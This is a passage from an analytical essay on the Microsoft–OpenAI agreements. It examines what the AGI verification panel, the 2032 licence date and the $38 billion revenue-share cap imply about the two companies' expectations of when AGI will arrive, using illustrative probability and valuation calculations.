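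OpenAI was also well placed to provide this insurance. Verified AGI would probably have made it much richer, so it would have had to honour the licence when it could best afford to. But Microsoft's shares in OpenAI would have risen in value at the same time, so Microsoft needed insurance less than a partner without a stake would have.

*Financial risk and the burdens of contracts* discusses a company that wants an artist to design sets for it to sell. The company offers her a royalty to encourage her to put in more time, but the offer also suggests that the company fears selling only a few sets and wants to limit what it pays her. It eventually agrees to a fixed fee, which puts the risk of poor sales on the company. The company probably sees that risk as smaller than the artist does, and it can bear it more easily.

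OpenAI might have let the licence continue after AGI because it thought AGI was unlikely before 2032, or because it expected to be rich enough afterwards not to mind. Both motives produce the same contract, but only the first reflects a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

The vagueness of AGI also does not show that the companies thought the clause would never matter. Grant, Kline and Quiggin find that parties who dislike risk will sign ambiguous contracts to share it. They apply their model to liquidated damages, sums that two parties fix in advance for a breach of contract to avoid arguing later about the real loss. The April amendment similarly replaced a disputable event with an end date and a cap.

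### Verification is not the same as arrival

All these calculations use the chance of verification, which can differ a great deal from the chance of AGI. Under the October terms, the chance of verification is the product of the chance that AGI arrives, the chance that OpenAI then declares it, and the chance that the panel then confirms it.

Suppose both companies think that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in any given year, that OpenAI would certainly declare it, and that the panel is as likely to reject the claim as to confirm it. If a rejection doesn't change the next year's chances, the yearly chance of verification is 15%. Removing the trigger is then worth $31.5 billion, compared with $48.6 billion if the panel were certain to confirm. An outsider who inferred the date of AGI from the $31.5 billion would conclude that the companies expected it by 2030, when they actually expected it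 by 2027.

If the panel's rejection were final, the value would be half of $48.6 billion, or $24.3 billion, which looks like a yearly chance of just under 11%. If OpenAI can try again but has only an 80% chance of declaring AGI, perhaps because it fears regulation, the yearly chance falls from 15% to 12%.

It is hard to guess how likely the panel was to agree. In *Satya Nadella and Sam Altman Jointly Address Key Issues*, Sharma's loose rendering of the October 2025 podcast, the host, Brad Gerstner, describes a jury that the two companies would pick together and that would decide fairly quickly. Altman and Nadella defend the process in this version and do not correct him. A jointly chosen jury would probably have been harder for OpenAI to convince than its own board, so even odds are a reasonable guess for a contested case.

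The panel could also have made the opposite mistake and confirmed that a system was AGI when it was not. Premature declarations mattered even more before October 2025, when OpenAI's board could decide alone. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration. To account for this possibility, the formula needs a second product: the chance that AGI has not arrived, times the chance that OpenAI declares it anyway, times the chance that the panel wrongly agrees.

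Suppose the yearly chance of AGI is 10%, and OpenAI would declare a real AGI 80% of the time and falsely declare one in 20% of the years without it. If its board decides alone, the chance that the clause is triggered is 8% plus 18%, or 26% a year. If a panel must also confirm the claim, and it confirms half of the true claims and a tenth of the false ones, the chance falls to 4% plus 1.8%, or 5.8% a year. In the $10 billion example, the panel reduces the value of removing the trigger from $45 billion to $14.5 billion, even though the companies' beliefs about AGI haven't changed.

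Microsoft may therefore have cared less about the trigger after October simply because it had a panel. This would explain why it could accept the AGI condition on the revenue share, regardless of when it expected AGI.

### Three readings of 2032

People have drawn different conclusions from the date on Microsoft's licence. One is that both companies thought AGI could well arrive before 2032. DevX, a trade site for software developers, argues similarly from the clause itself that the companies considered AGI important enough to deal with it in a contract. Fast Company's *What you can learn about the potential for AGI* describes how AI improved faster than the companies had expected in 2019, which made the date of AGI a point of contention between them.

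The best evidence for this reading comes from Altman. Reuters reports that after OpenAI's fundraising in early 2026, he told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing" and that OpenAI was therefore not making new deals that end when AGI arrives. Executives rarely connect a contract term so directly to when they expect AGI. The reasoning makes sense, because a ten-year deal that ends at AGI lasts only two years if AGI is two years away, and partners will pay less for it.

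However, Altman was talking about deals made in 2026, and he spoke just after raising $110 billion from investors who would like AGI to be close. He did not explain why OpenAI had accepted an AGI condition on its revenue share and API only four months earlier. The remark shows that OpenAI had come to see AGI cut-offs as a problem in its contracts, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI's leaders thought in October 2025, when they negotiated the 2032 date.

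Both companies could also have taken AGI before 2032 very seriously without expecting it. If the chance of verification is 5% a year, there is a 30% chance of it by the end of 2032, although it does not become more likely than not until 2039. A company with billions of dollars at stake should plan for a 30% chance.

Another reading is that Microsoft was insuring itself against a small risk. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reads the April amendment this way, arguing that Microsoft no longer depends on an abstract definition that is hard to prove, and that a symbolic declaration can no longer undo years of investment. The reported fear that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely supports the same reading of the October terms. Microsoft could have wanted protection against such a declaration even if it thought real AGI was decades away.

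A post on the personal blog monkfrom.earth describes the original clause as insurance too, but for OpenAI, calling it "a hedge against the success case". If OpenAI built something extraordinary, Microsoft could not keep profiting from it as before. By 2025 each company therefore wanted protection against the other benefiting too much from AGI, and neither needed to think AGI was probable to want it.

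The October terms fit the insurance reading fairly well. Microsoft secured the licence, which its products relied on, but AGI could still end the revenue share and the research rights. A company that expected AGI within three or four years would have had a strong reason to protect all three. But Microsoft may have tried to protect the other two and been refused, and no public information rules this out.

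On a third reading, the 2032 date came out of ordinary bargaining. Microsoft's rights already ran to 2030, and the companies extended them by two years during a much larger negotiation. OpenAI wanted to finish its recapitalisation by the end of 2025 because, Field reported, it could otherwise lose up to $10 billion of funding. Microsoft had to approve the change, and a longer licence was an obvious thing to ask for in return.

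In late 2024, according to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. This agrees with the claim by Musk's lawyer that the 2023 terms included AGI. If both were right, the October agreement extended Microsoft's existing right by only two years.

But Microsoft presented its rights to post-AGI models as new in October 2025, and its account of the contract is more reliable than the source's. The source may have been describing a term the companies were still negotiating, since OpenAI was about to announce its plan to restructure.

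According to the same report from late 2024, both companies were already considering removing the AGI clause altogether, about 16 months before they dropped it from the main terms. The idea therefore predates both agreements, which makes it less likely that a sudden change in expectations led to the April amendment.

Pressure to finish a deal also distorts its price. Suppose OpenAI puts the yearly chance of verification at 15% and would normally want $31.5 billion for removing the trigger. If it would lose $10 billion of value without a deal by the end of the year, it should accept as little as $21.5 billion. Someone who ignored the deadline would infer a yearly chance of about 9% from that price, and would think OpenAI more sceptical about AGI than it is. The actual loss may have been smaller than $10 billion, because OpenAI would have given investors shares in return for the funding. It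 could also have been larger if a failed restructuring had frightened other investors away.

The extension reading best explains the year, since nothing known about AI in October 2025 pointed to 2032, while adding two years to an existing date is a typical result of bargaining. The extension reading does not explain why the companies expressly included models made after AGI, and the insurance reading is much better at explaining this. Both companies probably took AGI seriously in the weak sense that neither treated it as impossible, but this does not help much with the date.

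### What the licence assumes about the world after AGI

A licence that lasts beyond AGI is useful only if software licences, customers and courts still exist afterwards. In 2019 OpenAI planned to license only "pre-AGI technologies", and it had warned investors that nobody knew what role money would play after AGI. Under the 2025 terms, AGI is another product that Microsoft can put into its office software.

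FeedBagel's *OpenAI Restructures AGI Deal with Microsoft* quotes a description of this change in mood, in which AGI used to look like a singularity and now "it feels like it'll just be a Tuesday". Altman made a similar assumption in the podcast when, by Sharma's account, he told Gerstner that even if OpenAI achieved superintelligence the next day, it would still want Microsoft's help getting products to people.

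The terms do not show that either company ruled out a more dramatic outcome. A contract can divide up money only if somebody will enforce it. If AGI led to a catastrophe, or to such abundance that nobody cared about Azure's sales, the licence would be worthless whatever its terms, so negotiators have no reason to seek protection in those cases.

This biases any estimate taken from the terms. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 60% chance of verified AGI by the end of 2032, but expects that in half of those cases the world would change too much for the licence to matter. She would bargain as if the chance were 30%. In the first table, that corresponds to a yearly chance of 5%, so she would bargain like someone who thinks verification will not become likely until 2039.

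The value of the right could also rise. The model assumes $10 billion a year throughout, but a licence to the first AGI might be worth far more than one to today's models. If the value triples once the panel verifies AGI, a yearly chance of 5% makes the removal worth about $38 billion. An outsider who still assumed $10 billion a year would infer a yearly chance of about 20% from that figure. Competition would limit the increase, since Microsoft could buy a similar system elsewhere if Anthropic or Google had also built one.

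These two errors push the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody outside the companies knows how large either is.

### The $38 billion cap as a forecast

The April 2026 amendment replaced an uncapped revenue share that AGI could end with a capped one that it cannot. OpenAI could reportedly have owed Microsoft up to $135 billion through 2030 under the old terms, and the new cap is reportedly $38 billion, or 28% of that maximum. One could naively infer that Microsoft thought there was a 72% chance that AGI would have cost it the money.

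A slightly better version of this calculation takes timing into account. Scaled up to total $135 billion, the yearly payments in the earlier example are $7.5 billion, $15 billion, $25 billion, $37.5 billion and $50 billion. With a 30% chance of verification each year, Microsoft would expect to receive $38.6 billion of this, almost exactly the cap. This seems to imply that the companies considered AGI more likely than not by the end of 2027 and 83% likely by the end of 2030.

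The inference fails partly because the $135 billion reported by The Information depends on OpenAI reaching its long-term revenue goals, and Microsoft's finance staff probably did not plan on that. The revenue-share rate is also uncertain, because OpenAI had been telling investors to expect about 8% by 2030, as The Decoder reported. The companies kept the rate at 20% in October, but Microsoft may still have expected OpenAI to seek a lower one later.

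The table shows how the answer changes with the starting figure, using the same growth in revenue each time.

| Assumption about uncapped payments through 2030 | Total | Yearly chance of verification that makes them worth $38 billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI meets its long-term goals and pays 20% | $135 billion | 30% |
| Same revenue, with the rate falling in equal steps to 8% | $74 billion | 18% |
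| Lower revenue, at 20% | $60 billion | 12% |
| OpenAI's revenue totals $190 billion, at 20% | $38 billion | 0% |

With the lower revenue in the third row, verification becomes more likely than not in 2031 instead of 2027. In the last row, the cap costs Microsoft nothing, so no date can be inferred. The rows differ only in OpenAI's sales and the rate it pays.

The calculation also treats $38 billion as a guaranteed payment, but that is the most Microsoft can receive. If OpenAI's revenue is lower than expected, Microsoft gets less.

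The most serious problem is that the companies changed several other terms on the same day. Microsoft made its licence non-exclusive, let OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud, and stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. Because Microsoft lost exclusivity, it seems to have given up more, which would raise the implied chance of AGI if the change to the trigger were all it got in return. But Microsoft also ended a dispute over Amazon that might have gone to court, and saved the revenue share it had been paying OpenAI. If it made the concessions for those reasons, the implied chance could be much lower, or zero.

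The cap may have been partly in Microsoft's interest. Microsoft owned about a quarter of OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a limit on what OpenAI owed Microsoft would make those shares easier to sell. So Microsoft could have accepted the $38 billion cap even if it expected no AGI before 2050.
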